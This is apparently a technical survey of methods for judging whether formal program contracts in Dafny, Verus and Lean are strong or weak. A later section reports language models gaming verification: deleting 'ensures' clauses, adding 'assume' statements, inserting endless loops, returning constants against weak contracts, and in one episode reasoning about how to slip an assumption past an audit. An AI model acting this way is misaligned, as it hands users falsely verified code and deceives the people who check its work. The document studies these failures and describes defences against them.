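A contract passes only if it handles every test correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts passed on 77.8% of tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts didn't compile. (The leading companies have since released newer models.) Without the tests that a contract should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that failed at least one test.

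Writing a program was often easier for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing the program's contract. Of 187 benchmark problems that have a single right answer per input and for which the model's contract was wrong, it had solved 153 in Python.

In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write contracts as Python functions and ran the contracts. The first set has 2,494 self-contained problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, with wrong outputs collected from faulty solutions by three language models. The second set has 500 issues in real projects, where a contract should accept the behaviour of the repaired code and reject that of the faulty code. The table gives the percentage of contracts that passed, for the best model on each set and the model that came second on both.

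| Model | Problems: correct | Problems: complete | Problems: both | Projects: correct | Projects: complete | Projects: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 19.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |

The contracts were more often too weak than too strict on the self-contained problems, but more often too strict on the real projects, where most rejected correct behaviour. Completeness was higher on the real projects, but this is weak evidence of quality because a contract that rejects nearly everything will also reject faulty code. Chen and colleagues found that many of these contracts misused other parts of the project or copied details of one implementation.

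### Faulty contracts that pass

If no test input takes a certain branch of a method, the tests can't detect a wrong clause about that branch. The example tests that came with the Java benchmarks were too few, so Misu and colleagues generated more and picked those that reached new branches or exposed new mutants. Five tests per method covered about 98% of the branches.

Tests that cover the branches can still miss a weak postcondition if the altered outputs are too similar to the right ones. Suppose a method returns the non-negative square root of a perfect square, and the postcondition requires only `r * r == n`. For n = 49, the right output is 7 and the altered outputs are 5, 6, 8, 9 and 0. The contract rejects all five and gets a perfect PostComp, yet it accepts −7. A test with n = 1 would expose the gap, because subtracting 2 from the right output gives −1. Feng and colleagues' LeetProof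 system, which tests contracts in a similar way, also changes the sign of integers, which would expose the gap for n = 49 too. But as they point out, the set of possible outputs is unlimited, so tests can't establish that a contract rejects every wrong one.

Even carefully checked contracts can accept wrong outputs. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems for Verus, tested its own trusted contracts on altered outputs and found 60 incomplete postconditions. For a problem whose answer is two positions in an array, one postcondition accepted the invalid positions −9 and −8.

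Wang and colleagues measured how much such tests miss. They wrote 11,641 test cases for 762 Verus tasks and applied them to 7,081 contracts that had verified. The tests rejected 23.6% of the contracts. Another 4,749 passed every available test, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of these equivalent to the trusted contract. Some of the others may be equivalent even though Verus did not prove it, or better than the trusted contract, so 63.2% is a lower limit on the share that are at least as good as the trusted contract.

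Wang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in a second experiment. They took contracts equivalent to the trusted ones, changed one clause in a known direction, and kept the change only if the program still verified.

| Change | Contracts | Detected by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

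One looser precondition omitted the clause N > 0. Every invalid test input also violated the clause requiring the array to have N elements, so the contract still rejected them all. An input with N = 0 and an empty array would have exposed the change.

The result in the last row follows from how the researchers built the tests. The correct outputs all came from the reference implementation. A stricter postcondition stayed in the experiment only if the verified program met it, and that program presumably behaves like the reference.

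Tasks with several right answers distort PostComp as they do mutation scores. Suppose a search for 20 in the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 has the recorded output 1. The rule for altering integers produces −1, 0, 2 and 3. A contract that accepts any match gets 0.5 because it accepts 2 and 3, which are also right, while one that requires the first match gets 1.0. An agent told to reach 0.75 would have a reason to require the first match.

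The procedure of Chen and colleagues counts any output that differs from the recorded one as wrong, so it can misjudge a contract when a problem has several valid answers. One of their problems asks for the positions of two numbers with a given sum, and their example contract accepts the positions in either order. If a model's solution returned 2, 1 where the recorded answer was 1, 2, a strict comparison would count the right answer as wrong and the contract as incomplete for accepting it. Huang and colleagues, who use rejected outputs as a training reward, avoid this problem by working with deterministic methods and judging contracts against the program's own behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* largely avoids it by using the contest site's own checker, which can accept any valid answer.

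## Proving that a contract is strong or weak

Tests with altered outputs check a contract on only a few inputs and a few wrong answers. A proof can cover every allowed input and every possible output, but only if the question is one a verifier can handle, such as whether the contract allows two different outputs for the same input.

### Calling the method twice

Silva and colleagues put this question to Dafny by having it reason about two calls to the same method. One of their examples returns the sums of neighbouring numbers in a list, so [1, 4, 2] gives [5, 6]. In simplified form, and without the method's body, the contract and the check look like this:

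```
method PairSums(n: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires n != []
  ensures |r| == |n| - 1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |r| ==> r[i] == n[i] + n[i+1]

method PairSumsCheck(n1: seq<int>, n2: seq<int>)
    returns (r1: seq<int>, r2: seq<int>)
  requires n1 != [] && n2 != []
  requires n1 == n2
  ensures r1 == r2
{
  r1 := PairSums(n1);
  r2 := PairSums(n2);
}
```

The check asserts that equal inputs give equal results. Dafny ignores the body of `PairSums` when it reasons about a call, so it can't rely on the program being deterministic. It can assume only that `r1` and `r2` each satisfy the postcondition, so it can prove them equal only if the contract allows just one result for each input.

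For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, the check amounts to this formula:

∀x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂: P(x₁) ∧ P(x₂) ∧ x₁ = x₂ ∧ Q(x₁, y₁) ∧ Q(x₂, y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂

For any allowed input x and any two outputs that the contract accepts for it, setting x₁ = x₂ = x shows that the two outputs are equal. So A(x), the set of accepted outputs, has at most one element.

A check that a contract accepts at most one output per input also passes if the contract accepts none. A contract whose postcondition is `false` passes because Dafny can prove anything after a call that guarantees `false`. Silva and colleagues therefore also verify the original method against the contract. If it meets the contract, it returns an acceptable output for every allowed input, so A(x) can't be empty. They add the `assert false` test to look for a precondition that allows no input. *Computer-Assisted Program Reasoning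 Based on a Relational Semantics of Programs* (2012) had already recommended proving, before any other verification, that a specification accepts some output and rejects some output. It described accepting every output as a typical beginner's error.

A method may modify an array passed to it, so the check gives each of the two calls its own array with the same contents. Otherwise, the second call would start with whatever the first call left in the array. The check compares the arrays' final contents as well as the returned values.

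A strong contract can fail the check. Dafny rejects `PairSumsCheck` as written above, although the contract fixes every element of the result. It needs a few added assertions to prove that two lists with equal elements are equal lists. The contract of the Dafny sort would probably need more help, because the argument is inductive. Two ascending lists with the same elements must begin with the same smallest element, and the same reasoning then applies to the rest of each list. In Dafny, this becomes a lemma that calls itself. Silva and colleagues found 72 strong contracts that Dafny couldn't confirm without hints. The finished proofs of 59 of them contain a lemma, and all of those lemmas are recursive. Dafny's attempts without hints had ended after a median of 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit would hardly have helped.

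Outside Dafny, *SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which language models write contracts for C programs, gives its reviewing agent a similar check for the verifier Frama-C. If the verifier proves that two results m and n are equal, the contract fixes the return value.

### Why a check with one call misses strong contracts

Silva and colleagues built on a check from *VeriEquivBench*, whose researchers wanted to grade contracts without a trusted reference. They award what they call an equivalence score if the code meets its contract and the contract, in turn, allows only what the code returns. For the second half, their check makes one call and compares the result with an arbitrary value. Their example is a method for the larger of two integers, whose contract requires only that the result be at least `a`:

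```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
{
  m := *;
  assume m >= a;
  var v := Max(a, b);
  assert v == m;
}
```

The line `m := *` gives `m` an arbitrary value, and the next line restricts it to values that satisfy the postcondition. The assertion fails because, for inputs 1 and 2, `v` could be 2 and `m` could be 7. If the contract also required the result to be at least `b` and equal to one of the inputs, the assertion would hold.

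The one-call check is logically the same test as calling the method twice, but an arbitrary value lacks facts that Dafny attaches to a value returned by a method. Silva and colleagues show this with a method that returns a new array containing the squares of the input. Its contract fixes the length and every element, but the one-call check fails. Dafny can't prove that the arbitrary array existed when the call began, so it can't conclude that the call left the array unchanged, and it can no longer use what the check assumed about the contents. Assuming that the array already exists would repair the check. Two real calls don't need this added assumption, because Dafny can prove that the first result exists before the second call starts.

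One of the repairs in *VeriEquivBench* may have the same cause. The researchers ran their check on 50 Dafny methods with expert-written contracts, and 14 failed. One of the 14 swaps the first and last elements of an array, and its contract specifies the final value at every position. The researchers judged the contract ambiguous because it didn't require the array to keep its length, and added that requirement. But a Dafny array can never change its length, so the added clause excludes no program, and the contract was already strong.

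The researchers also applied the check to three whole collections. It passed 76.22% of the examples in Dafny-Synthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench, and 43.09% in DafnyBench, whose makers never meant its contracts to be complete. Since strong contracts can fail the check, these figures are lower limits on the share of strong contracts. Passing is much better evidence than failing, but Silva and colleagues found that the earlier tool omits one of the comparisons when a method both modifies an array and returns it, so it could accept a weak contract. This never happened in their data.

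### Proving weakness with a second program

To prove that a contract is weak, one needs a second program that verifies against the same contract and an allowed input for which the two programs return different outputs. Both outputs satisfy the postcondition, so the contract accepts at least two outputs for that input. A failed check doesn't show that a contract is weak.

Silva and colleagues' example is the ladder method, which computes how many rungs to add so that no step on the way up exceeds a given distance. Slightly rewritten, its contract reads:

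```
method LadderRungs(heights: array<int>, maxStep: int)
    returns (added: int)
  requires heights.Length > 0 && maxStep > 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < heights.Length ==> heights[k] > 0
  requires forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < heights.Length ==> heights[j] < heights[k]
  ensures added >= 0
```

The preconditions require the ladder to have at least one rung and the heights to be positive and increasing. But the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so Dafny accepts a second program that consists of one assignment, `added := 0`. If a ladder has a single rung at height 463 and the maximum step is 1, a climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462. The original method correctly returns 462, but the second program returns 0.

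DafnyCert automatically looks for pairs of methods that satisfy the same contract but behave differently. It makes mutants of the original method with MutDafny and keeps those that verify against the unchanged contract. A surviving mutant may be equivalent to the original, so DafnyCert runs both on up to 200 allowed inputs and compares the results. Any difference proves that the two are not equivalent, so a person doesn't have to sort the survivors by hand.

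Random inputs are of little use for the ladder, because a random list of numbers is almost never positive and increasing. DafnyCert recognises common kinds of preconditions and builds inputs that satisfy them. This gave at least one allowed input for 96.4% of the methods in the study, compared with 87.8% when it drew inputs at random and discarded those that broke the precondition.

Silva and colleagues added nine mutation rules to MutDafny's 40 after inspecting methods for which no mutant had survived. One rule swaps the first two elements of a list, and another replaces the whole body with default results such as 0. In a sample of 491 methods, 431 of which had weak contracts, the body-replacing rule alone exposed 68.7% of the weak contracts while producing 0.6% of all the mutants. Together with the swap, it exposed 77.0%. DafnyCert uses twelve rules, which found as many weak contracts in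 the sample as all 49 did, with less than a quarter of the mutants. Under a time limit of 300 seconds per method, the twelve rules found more than the full set (402 against 381), because the full set often ran out of time.

### What the validator checks

DafnyCert writes each proof into a file, which Silva and colleagues call a certificate. The file contains the original method and contract, the generated check, and marked regions for whatever the proof needs, such as hints, a second program or an input. A separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects the file.

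| The validator requires that | This guards against | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| outside the marked regions, the file matches a template regenerated from the original | a changed method, contract or check | both |
| the marked regions contain no assumptions, axioms or unproved lemmas | a proof that assumes its result | both |
| Dafny verifies the file | a false claim | both |
| `assert false` at the end of the check fails | a precondition that no input meets | strength |
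| both programs get equal inputs in separate storage | a difference that comes from the inputs | weakness |
| a run passes the precondition checks and gives different outputs | a forbidden input, or programs that agree | weakness |

Anyone who accepts a certificate has to trust Dafny, its solver and the validator, but not whoever wrote the certificate. Accepting a certificate of weakness also requires trusting Dafny's compiler, because the last check runs the programs. Silva and colleagues test the precondition in that run instead of proving it, because Dafny may reach its resource limit trying to prove that a particular list of 100 elements is sorted, while compiled code can check this immediately.

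For a strength certificate, Silva and colleagues have to assume that the precondition allows some input, because a failed `assert false` may only mean that the solver missed a contradiction. A weakness certificate doesn't need this assumption, because the run uses an actual input. An allowed input would also remove the assumption from most strength certificates, as DafnyCert's generator finds one for nearly all methods.

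The validator also makes it safe to use a language model. DafnyCert left 340 methods without a certificate. The researchers completed four by hand and gave the other 336 to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, which could call the validator and correct rejected attempts. The validator accepted a certificate for every method, 279 on the first try, at a total cost of $90.09. If the model had weakened the contract or added an assumption, its certificate would have failed one of the first two checks in the table.

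### Certifying 3,910 methods

The methods come from Dafny-Synthesis, for which GPT-4 and PaLM-2 wrote solutions to short programming tasks, and from *VeriEquivBench*, which is based on LeetCode problems. Silva and colleagues left out 2,880 other methods, 2,612 of them because Dafny couldn't verify them.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyCert found a certificate | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 (91.3%) |
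| people or Claude supplied one | 72 | 268 | 340 |
| **Total** | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

The search for weakness usually failed because it did not find a suitable input. For 107 of the 268 weak contracts it found no allowed input, and for 145 it found allowed inputs but none that showed a difference.

The share of weak contracts is high, at 85%, because language models wrote the contracts in both collections, and for most of them *VeriEquivBench* accepted a contract that verifies even if it is incomplete. In Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of 218 contracts are weak.

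Both collections already had labels, and the certificates contradict 638 of them (16.3%).

| Collection | Methods | Labelled strong, proved weak | Labelled weak, proved strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 19 | 1 |
| *VeriEquivBench* | 3,692 | 315 | 303 |
| of which files with a single method | 1,534 | 252 | 88 |

People labelled the contracts in Dafny-Synthesis, and in 19 of the 20 disagreements over that dataset, the annotator had called a weak contract strong. This suggests that people are more likely to overlook a missing requirement than to think one is missing when it isn't. Some of those labels may still be defensible, because some tasks allow several correct answers.

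The labels in *VeriEquivBench* are less meaningful because they record which step produced each contract. A language model first translated each problem description into a contract, which didn't have to verify, and the builders labelled it "strong". The model then wrote verified code with its own contract, which they labelled "weak". Each label also covers a whole file, which may hold several methods, so the single-method files give the fairest comparison. Among them, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) are weak. Two of the researchers also read ten of the 88 contracts that were labelled weak but proved strong, and found that all ten match their task descriptions. For five of the ten, the "strong" contract for the same task had no postcondition.

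### Certificates compared with other verdicts

Silva and colleagues used the completed certificates as a standard for judging three tools, including *ProofPulse* (2026), which three of the four researchers had built earlier. *ProofPulse* rates contracts based on coverage: a contract is strong if the proof of the postcondition uses every line of the code. *VeriEquivBench*'s check proves some contracts strong, and the comparison counts the rest as weak.

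| Tool | Proved strong (of 587) | Proved weak (of 3,323) | Wrong or missing verdicts | Correlation with the certificates | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriEquivBench*'s check | 453 | 0 | 370 | 0.66 | 2.1 hours |
| *ProofPulse* | 0 | 0 | 625 | 0.49 | 4.2 hours |
| DafnyCert | 515 | 3,055 | 98 | 0.90 | 58.0 hours |

A correlation of 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance, and 1 means that every verdict is right. The comparison somewhat favours DafnyCert, because any verdict it backs with a certificate is right by construction. The 62 additional strong contracts are a fairer measure of its check, though some of them come from better handling of Dafny's syntax and types. *ProofPulse* classified 393 weak contracts as strong. The proof of a weak contract can use every line of a program, as it would for a sort whose contract requires only ascending order.

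DafnyCert spent 42.1 of its 58.0 hours on the 3,055 contracts it proved weak, mostly verifying mutants. The 515 automatic proofs of strength took 0.3 hours in total.

When DafnyCert finds no certificate, it falls back on the mutation score and classifies a contract as strong only if the verifier rejected every mutant. On the 324 methods where this happened, the classification had a correlation of 0.10 with the contracts' actual strength. Only 11 of the 72 strong contracts scored 100%, because equivalent mutants lowered the scores of the rest. Another 21 contracts scored 100% although they were weak, so a perfect score was wrong about two times out of three. Lowering the threshold to 83% would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but choosing that threshold required knowing which contracts were strong. The score would probably do better on an ordinary sample, because these are the methods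 on which mutation had already failed to expose a weakness.

### One accepted output, but the wrong one

The single output that a strong contract accepts may still be the wrong one. When the *VeriEquivBench* researchers asked language models to write both code and contract for newly composed problems, GPT-5 did best, with matching pairs for only 2.65% of problems. Many of these pairs solved a simplified version of the task. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, would surely match code and contract more often, but a higher rate would not remove the incentive to simplify the task.

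*VeriEquivBench* therefore also has a language model translate the contract back into plain language, so that the user can compare it with the request. This comparison is a judgment rather than a proof, and in the benchmark itself another language model makes it in place of the user. In a test on already filtered contracts, the judging model approved 82.98%.

The assumption that methods are deterministic rules out other useful programs. A contract for shuffling a deck of cards should accept every order of the deck, so proving that the contract is weak does not help its author.

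The results also do not show how the method would fare on large systems, and there are no certificates yet for the sort of code in which IronFleet's missing clause went unnoticed. Silva and colleagues point out that their examples are self-contained exercises with few parameters, whereas industrial Dafny code has more data that methods can change and a more complicated structure, which they expect to make their approach harder to apply.

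### Proving a contract equivalent to a reference

If a trusted contract already exists, one can instead prove that a new contract is equivalent to it, as Feng and colleagues did with VERINA's references. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, uses Dafny to check that the two contracts have equivalent preconditions and equivalent postconditions, and that the generated program returns the same output as the trusted program for every allowed input. Comparing contracts works even if a task has several right answers. For example, two contracts that both accept any matching index are equivalent, although each is weak. The comparison depends entirely on the reference contract, but it also detects a strong contract for the wrong task, which the two-call check accepts.

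CLEVER, a Lean benchmark from 2025, relies on this kind of proof. It has 161 short programming tasks adapted from the Python collection HumanEval. A model reads the description, writes a contract without seeing the reference contract, and then has to prove the two equivalent. In the original evaluation, the best result for this stage was 3 of the 161 tasks.

For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters gave the tasks to three coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove equivalence had to explain why. It could say that it had run out of ideas, that one of the contracts was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. The researchers combined Claude's runs into one verdict per task and inspected Claude's arguments.

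| Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| the reference contract is flawed | 80 |
| a helper function supplied with the task is flawed | 1 |
| Claude proved its contract equivalent to the reference | 65 |
| both contracts are defensible, but they differ | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid contract | 2 |

They sent the findings to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed and accepted all of them and began correcting the benchmark. The other two agents, whose reports played no part in the verdicts, had between them reported faults in the reference or the helper in 77 of the 81 faulty tasks. They had also reported faults in 8 sound references.

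Some of the flawed references describe a different task. One for encrypting a message shifts the letters the wrong way and so decrypts it, and another selects the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest. Most of them (48 of the 80) misuse the notation. In 15 references, a condition that should have been assumed was written as a requirement. For example, a contract about remainders requires the divisor to be positive instead of assuming it is, so no program can satisfy the contract when the divisor is 0.

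Other methods had missed most of these errors. Feng and colleagues flagged 18 by testing the references with random values. Trying to prove a program correct against each reference exposed about half of the faulty tasks. On 34 of the 81, Claude wrote a program that met the flawed contract, which was easier when the flaw made the contract weaker.

The 13 tasks with two defensible readings are harder to fix, because neither contract is wrong. One task asks for a root of a polynomial. Claude's contracts required an exact root, while the reference accepts an approximation, which the description never mentions. The researchers tried to handle such differences by asking Claude for several readings of each task. For 105 tasks it wrote 290 contracts, but only 15, covering 11 tasks, matched the reference.

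Even a completed proof can be empty. CLEVER's theorem has the form

∀f: (∀x: P(f, x)) ⟺ (∀x: Q(f, x))

where f is a program and P and Q are the two contracts. It requires the same programs to satisfy both contracts. If no program satisfies either one, both sides are false for every f, and the theorem holds. Suppose one contract describes sorting and the other describes reversing a list, and both contain a clause that is impossible for the empty list. They would count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences without being dishonest about it: the contracts really were equivalent in this sense. Comparing P(f, x) with Q(f, x) separately for each input would close the gap, and so would requiring a program that provably meets each contract.

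### When an equivalence proof fails

A proof of equivalence is reliable evidence, but an attempt may fail only because the prover is too weak. Yang and colleagues use the term "evaluation duality" for the problem that judging contracts requires a strong prover, while judging provers requires good contracts. They measured the effect on HumanEval with contracts in Rocq, a proof assistant. For 29 problems, both a human-written contract and a model-written one had passed their tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover they tried, proved both directions of the equivalence for 9 of them, one direction for 3, and neither for 17. The researchers read the 3 half-proved pairs and found that all were equivalent.

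The figure of 9 out of 29 therefore greatly understates how many contracts were right, and Yang and colleagues conclude that equivalence proofs shouldn't be the main measure. They prefer proofs about concrete test cases, which are easier but cover only the outputs someone chose to test.

Part of the objection is now out of date. Their prover had three attempts per proof, with error messages in between, whereas the agents in the CLEVER audit could search Lean's library and work for an hour or more. In Claude's first run, only 4 of the 161 comparisons ran out of time. In almost all the other failures, Claude argued that the two contracts really differed. Results still varied between agents, and about a tenth of Kimi's proof attempts hit a four-hour limit.

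*AuXSpec* (2026) needs no outside reference because each Lean file contains two versions of the same postcondition, one that can be run on test cases and one written as a logical description. A theorem states that they agree on all valid inputs. For the two models trained on this task, the theorem held for 99.2% of the outputs that had already passed the tests and satisfied a panel of model judges. Test results for the first version are therefore good evidence about the second, but the two will also agree if both misstate the task in the same way.

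## Models that weaken specifications until verification passes

DafnyCert's validator protects readers even from a dishonest author, because it rebuilds the original contract and rejects added assumptions. Most programs that language models verify come with nothing but the verifier's verdict. An argument with three premises explains how that verdict can mislead:

1. The verifier checks code against a contract and nothing else.
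2. The model keeps trying until the verifier accepts its work, or its training rewards acceptance.
3. The model can influence the contract.

So an accepted program need not do what the user wanted.

Retrying until verification passes can by itself favour weak contracts. Suppose a model writes a complete contract nine times out of ten and a weak one otherwise, and its proofs succeed one time in ten against a complete contract and every time against a weak one. In 100 attempts, 9 of the 90 complete contracts verify, and so do all 10 weak ones, so 10 of the 19 accepted programs have a weak contract.

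The conclusion can hold without premise 3. A user can prevent the model from changing the contract, but the contract may already be weak, or the model may assume the part it can't prove. A program can therefore pass verification undeservedly in four ways. In each row of the table, a sort that overwrites the array with zeros passes verification.

| Route | Who supplied the contract | Why the verifier accepts the zeros |
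|---|---|---|
| writing a weak contract | the model | the model's contract requires only ascending order |
| editing a given contract | the user | the model deletes the clause about keeping the same elements |
| assuming what it should prove | the user | the model adds an `assume` statement that the elements are the same |
| exploiting a weak contract | the user | the user's contract never had the clause about the elements |

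### Houdini

Tools selected specifications for passing verification long before language models did. Houdini, an annotation assistant for the Java checker ESC/Java, had the highest verification rate in the comparison by Misu and colleagues but produced almost no adequate contracts. It checks the clauses and deletes the refuted ones, repeating until the checker refutes none of those left. The repetition is necessary because deleting one clause can make another fail, as when a postcondition depends on a deleted loop invariant.

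If a routine for finding the largest element of an array has a loop that stops one step early, Houdini might propose candidate postconditions that the result is at least as large as the first element, that it occurs in the array, and that it is at least as large as every element. The checker refutes the last one. A person would take this as a sign of a bug, but Houdini deletes the clause as a wrong guess, and the faulty routine then verifies. A correct routine can lose the same clause if no template produces the invariant needed to prove it.

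A language model can propose richer clauses than a template can, but if it deletes every clause that fails to verify, its final specification will be as weak as one built from a template.

### Writing a weak contract

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models weaken what they were asked to specify. VeriFast verifies programs that work with memory through pointers. The researchers prepared three versions of each of 303 C functions. One described the behaviour in plain language, one had a formal contract, and one had a fuller contract with details the proof needs, such as limits on integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then wrote whatever was missing. At least two researchers compared each of the 2,727 resulting contracts with the version the model had received.

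| What the model received | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Changed in another way | Functions verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain language | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 | 24.6% |
| formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 | 29.5% |
| fuller formal contract | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 | 39.9% |

Models weakened 12.5% of the contracts they wrote from plain language, but only 2 of the 1,818 they received in formal notation. Each model had a single attempt and never saw a verifier error, so these figures don't show that models weaken contracts in order to pass. Gemini weakened the fewest contracts (17, against 43 for Claude and 56 for GPT-4o) and also had the highest verification rate. The most likely cause of the weakening is ambiguity, which also led the human judges to disagree more than 275 times about the contracts written from plain language.

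The comparison also can't detect weaknesses in the original contract. For example, `append_tail` adds a value to the end of a linked list, but its formal contract requires only that the list contain no cycles before and after the call. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy this contract, yet a model that reproduces the contract exactly counts as having preserved the behaviour.

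When Lahiri let a model write the contract, program and proof together, more than half of its proofs for buggy programs relied on an unjustified precondition.

### Editing the contract or assuming the goal

In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), researchers had a model write Rust programs with contracts and proofs, kept those that Verus accepted, and trained the next model on them. Two rounds produced 6.9 million verified programs. A program that passes improperly does more damage here than in ordinary use, because the next model learns from it. The researchers warn that without filtering, "the model will tend to cheat more and more", and that smaller models are especially prone to this, but they give no rates.

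They name changes to the contract as the most common pattern. One model had to prove a fact about a set of numbers:

```
proof fn nat_set_size(s: Set<nat>, bound: nat)
  requires
    forall |i: nat| (0 <= i < bound <==> s.contains(i)),
  ensures
    s.finite(),
    s.len() == bound,
```

The model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the last two conditions into preconditions. The proof could then assume the facts it was supposed to establish.

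Other models left the contract alone and assumed the goal. In a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold, one model wrote the loop without any invariant and then added an `assume` statement that repeated the postcondition. In a function that computes a running maximum, another model put an endless loop just before the return. Verus accepted the postcondition because no execution reaches the return.

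The researchers use a different filter for each pattern:

- For contracts, a parser turns each function's specification into a tree, and the checker computes a fingerprint of the tree. It rejects the program if any fingerprint has changed or a function has disappeared.
- For assumptions, the checker looks for keywords such as `assume`, `admit` and `external_body` in the program before and after the model's work, and rejects any that the model added.
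- For endless loops, newer versions of Verus require every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which obliges the programmer to prove that it stops.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reports results for Qwen models of five sizes, trained on DafnyBench with instructions to leave the contract unchanged. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed an integrity audit, depending on model size. The paper describes this as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told not to touch. This is an upper limit on deliberate weakening, because the audit also rejects stricter contracts, accidental changes and added assumptions. The models in the VeriFast study made changes of any kind to about 5% of the formal contracts they received, but those models were larger and were allowed to make changes.

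### Exploiting a contract that is already weak

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) blocked contract edits and still got programs that didn't do the task. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny tasks, each with a description, a contract and an empty method body. The model wrote eight programs for each task, and training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. A program scored 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or switched off verification. Otherwise, it scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither.

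On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Compiling alone earned 0.1, so an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read the outputs for the five tasks logged at every checkpoint. The method bodies had become very short, often a single line, and hardly changed between checkpoints.

One of the five, Cowbell Packing, had a contract that required only `result >= 0`. The model wrote `result := 0`. Another asked for the area of a farm that is left after some of it has been used. Its contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function defined in the same file as `a * b - a - b + 1`, and the model called that function. Tan lists three patterns:

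| Pattern | What the task or the reward offers | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| trivial specification | a postcondition that omits most of the task | return a constant |
| specification leakage | a helper function that already computes the answer | call the helper |
| optimizing for compilation | partial credit for code that compiles | write valid templates that prove nothing |

These cases are not equally serious for a user, because only the trivial specification lets a wrong program pass verification. The farm program is correct on every allowed input, and its contract is strong. The leak spoils the exercise as training material, but the program would still work for someone who needed the area. Programs in the last row don't pass verification.

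Five logged tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from weak contracts, but the training method makes it plausible that they mattered. The model learns from a task only if some of its eight programs score higher than others. If each program verifies with probability p, and one ignores the credit for compiling, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

For p = 0.05 this is 34%, and for p = 0.001 it is 0.8%. An untrained model will occasionally write a program that returns a constant, but it will hardly ever write a correct algorithm with invariants. Much of the early learning therefore comes from tasks with weak contracts.

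Tan repaired the data by having Claude Opus 4.5 grade 2,334 Dafny tasks on how faithful their contracts were to the description, how much of the answer they leaked and how difficult the tasks were. He kept 1,149, including only 196 of the 677 from the original source. When he repeated the training on the filtered set, the average score on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter removed easy tasks, which must explain part of the fall, and the new set also drew on other sources, so the difference doesn't measure exploitation. A larger model with four attempts per task and access to the verifier's messages ended at 31.1% verified.

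The repair depends on a language model to judge whether a contract is faithful. Such judgments can be wrong, as Silva and colleagues showed when their certificates contradicted hundreds of existing labels.

### Error or intent

All of this evidence can be explained without assuming that a model intends to deceive. Houdini has no aims, and it produces the same kind of contract. In the VeriFast study, the models had nothing to gain from weakening. The deleted `ensures` is a single word, so the deletion could be deliberate or accidental, and the verifier responds the same way to both. Training then makes any mistake that scored well more frequent. The Cowbell program did what its contract required, and it is unclear from the logs whether the model considered the description at all.

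An episode in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* comes closer to showing intent. The model used an unchecked assumption to get past an infeasible contract, and the audit penalized it. In the next turn, the model reasoned openly about whether an assumption phrased differently would get past the check. It was looking for a way around a rule, not misreading the task. But this is one episode, and the task had no honest solution, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this when an honest solution exists.

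Reading a model's reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect intent. The same paper cites earlier research in which penalizing reasoning that revealed such behaviour taught models to hide it. Its audit therefore examines only the submitted program.

### Locking the contract and its definitions

The simplest defence is to keep a copy of the contract and compare it with the one in the submitted program. Tan compared the text of the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, ignoring spaces. This catches a deleted clause, but not a change to something the clause refers to. In the Dafny sort, a model could leave both `ensures` clauses alone and redefine the predicate that one of them uses:

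```
predicate isSorted(list: seq<int>) { true }
```

The contract reads exactly as before, and it no longer requires any order.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, close this gap with a contract lock. They used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to build verified versions of 37 published algorithms, most of them on graphs. The model reads the publication and drafts the contract, and a person reviews it. The lock then records the approved contract and every definition it depends on, including those in libraries. If any of them changes, the tool accepts the new version only after the user explicitly confirms it. Other checks ensure that the model adds only proof code, leaves the generated program unchanged, and uses no axioms or `assume` statements.

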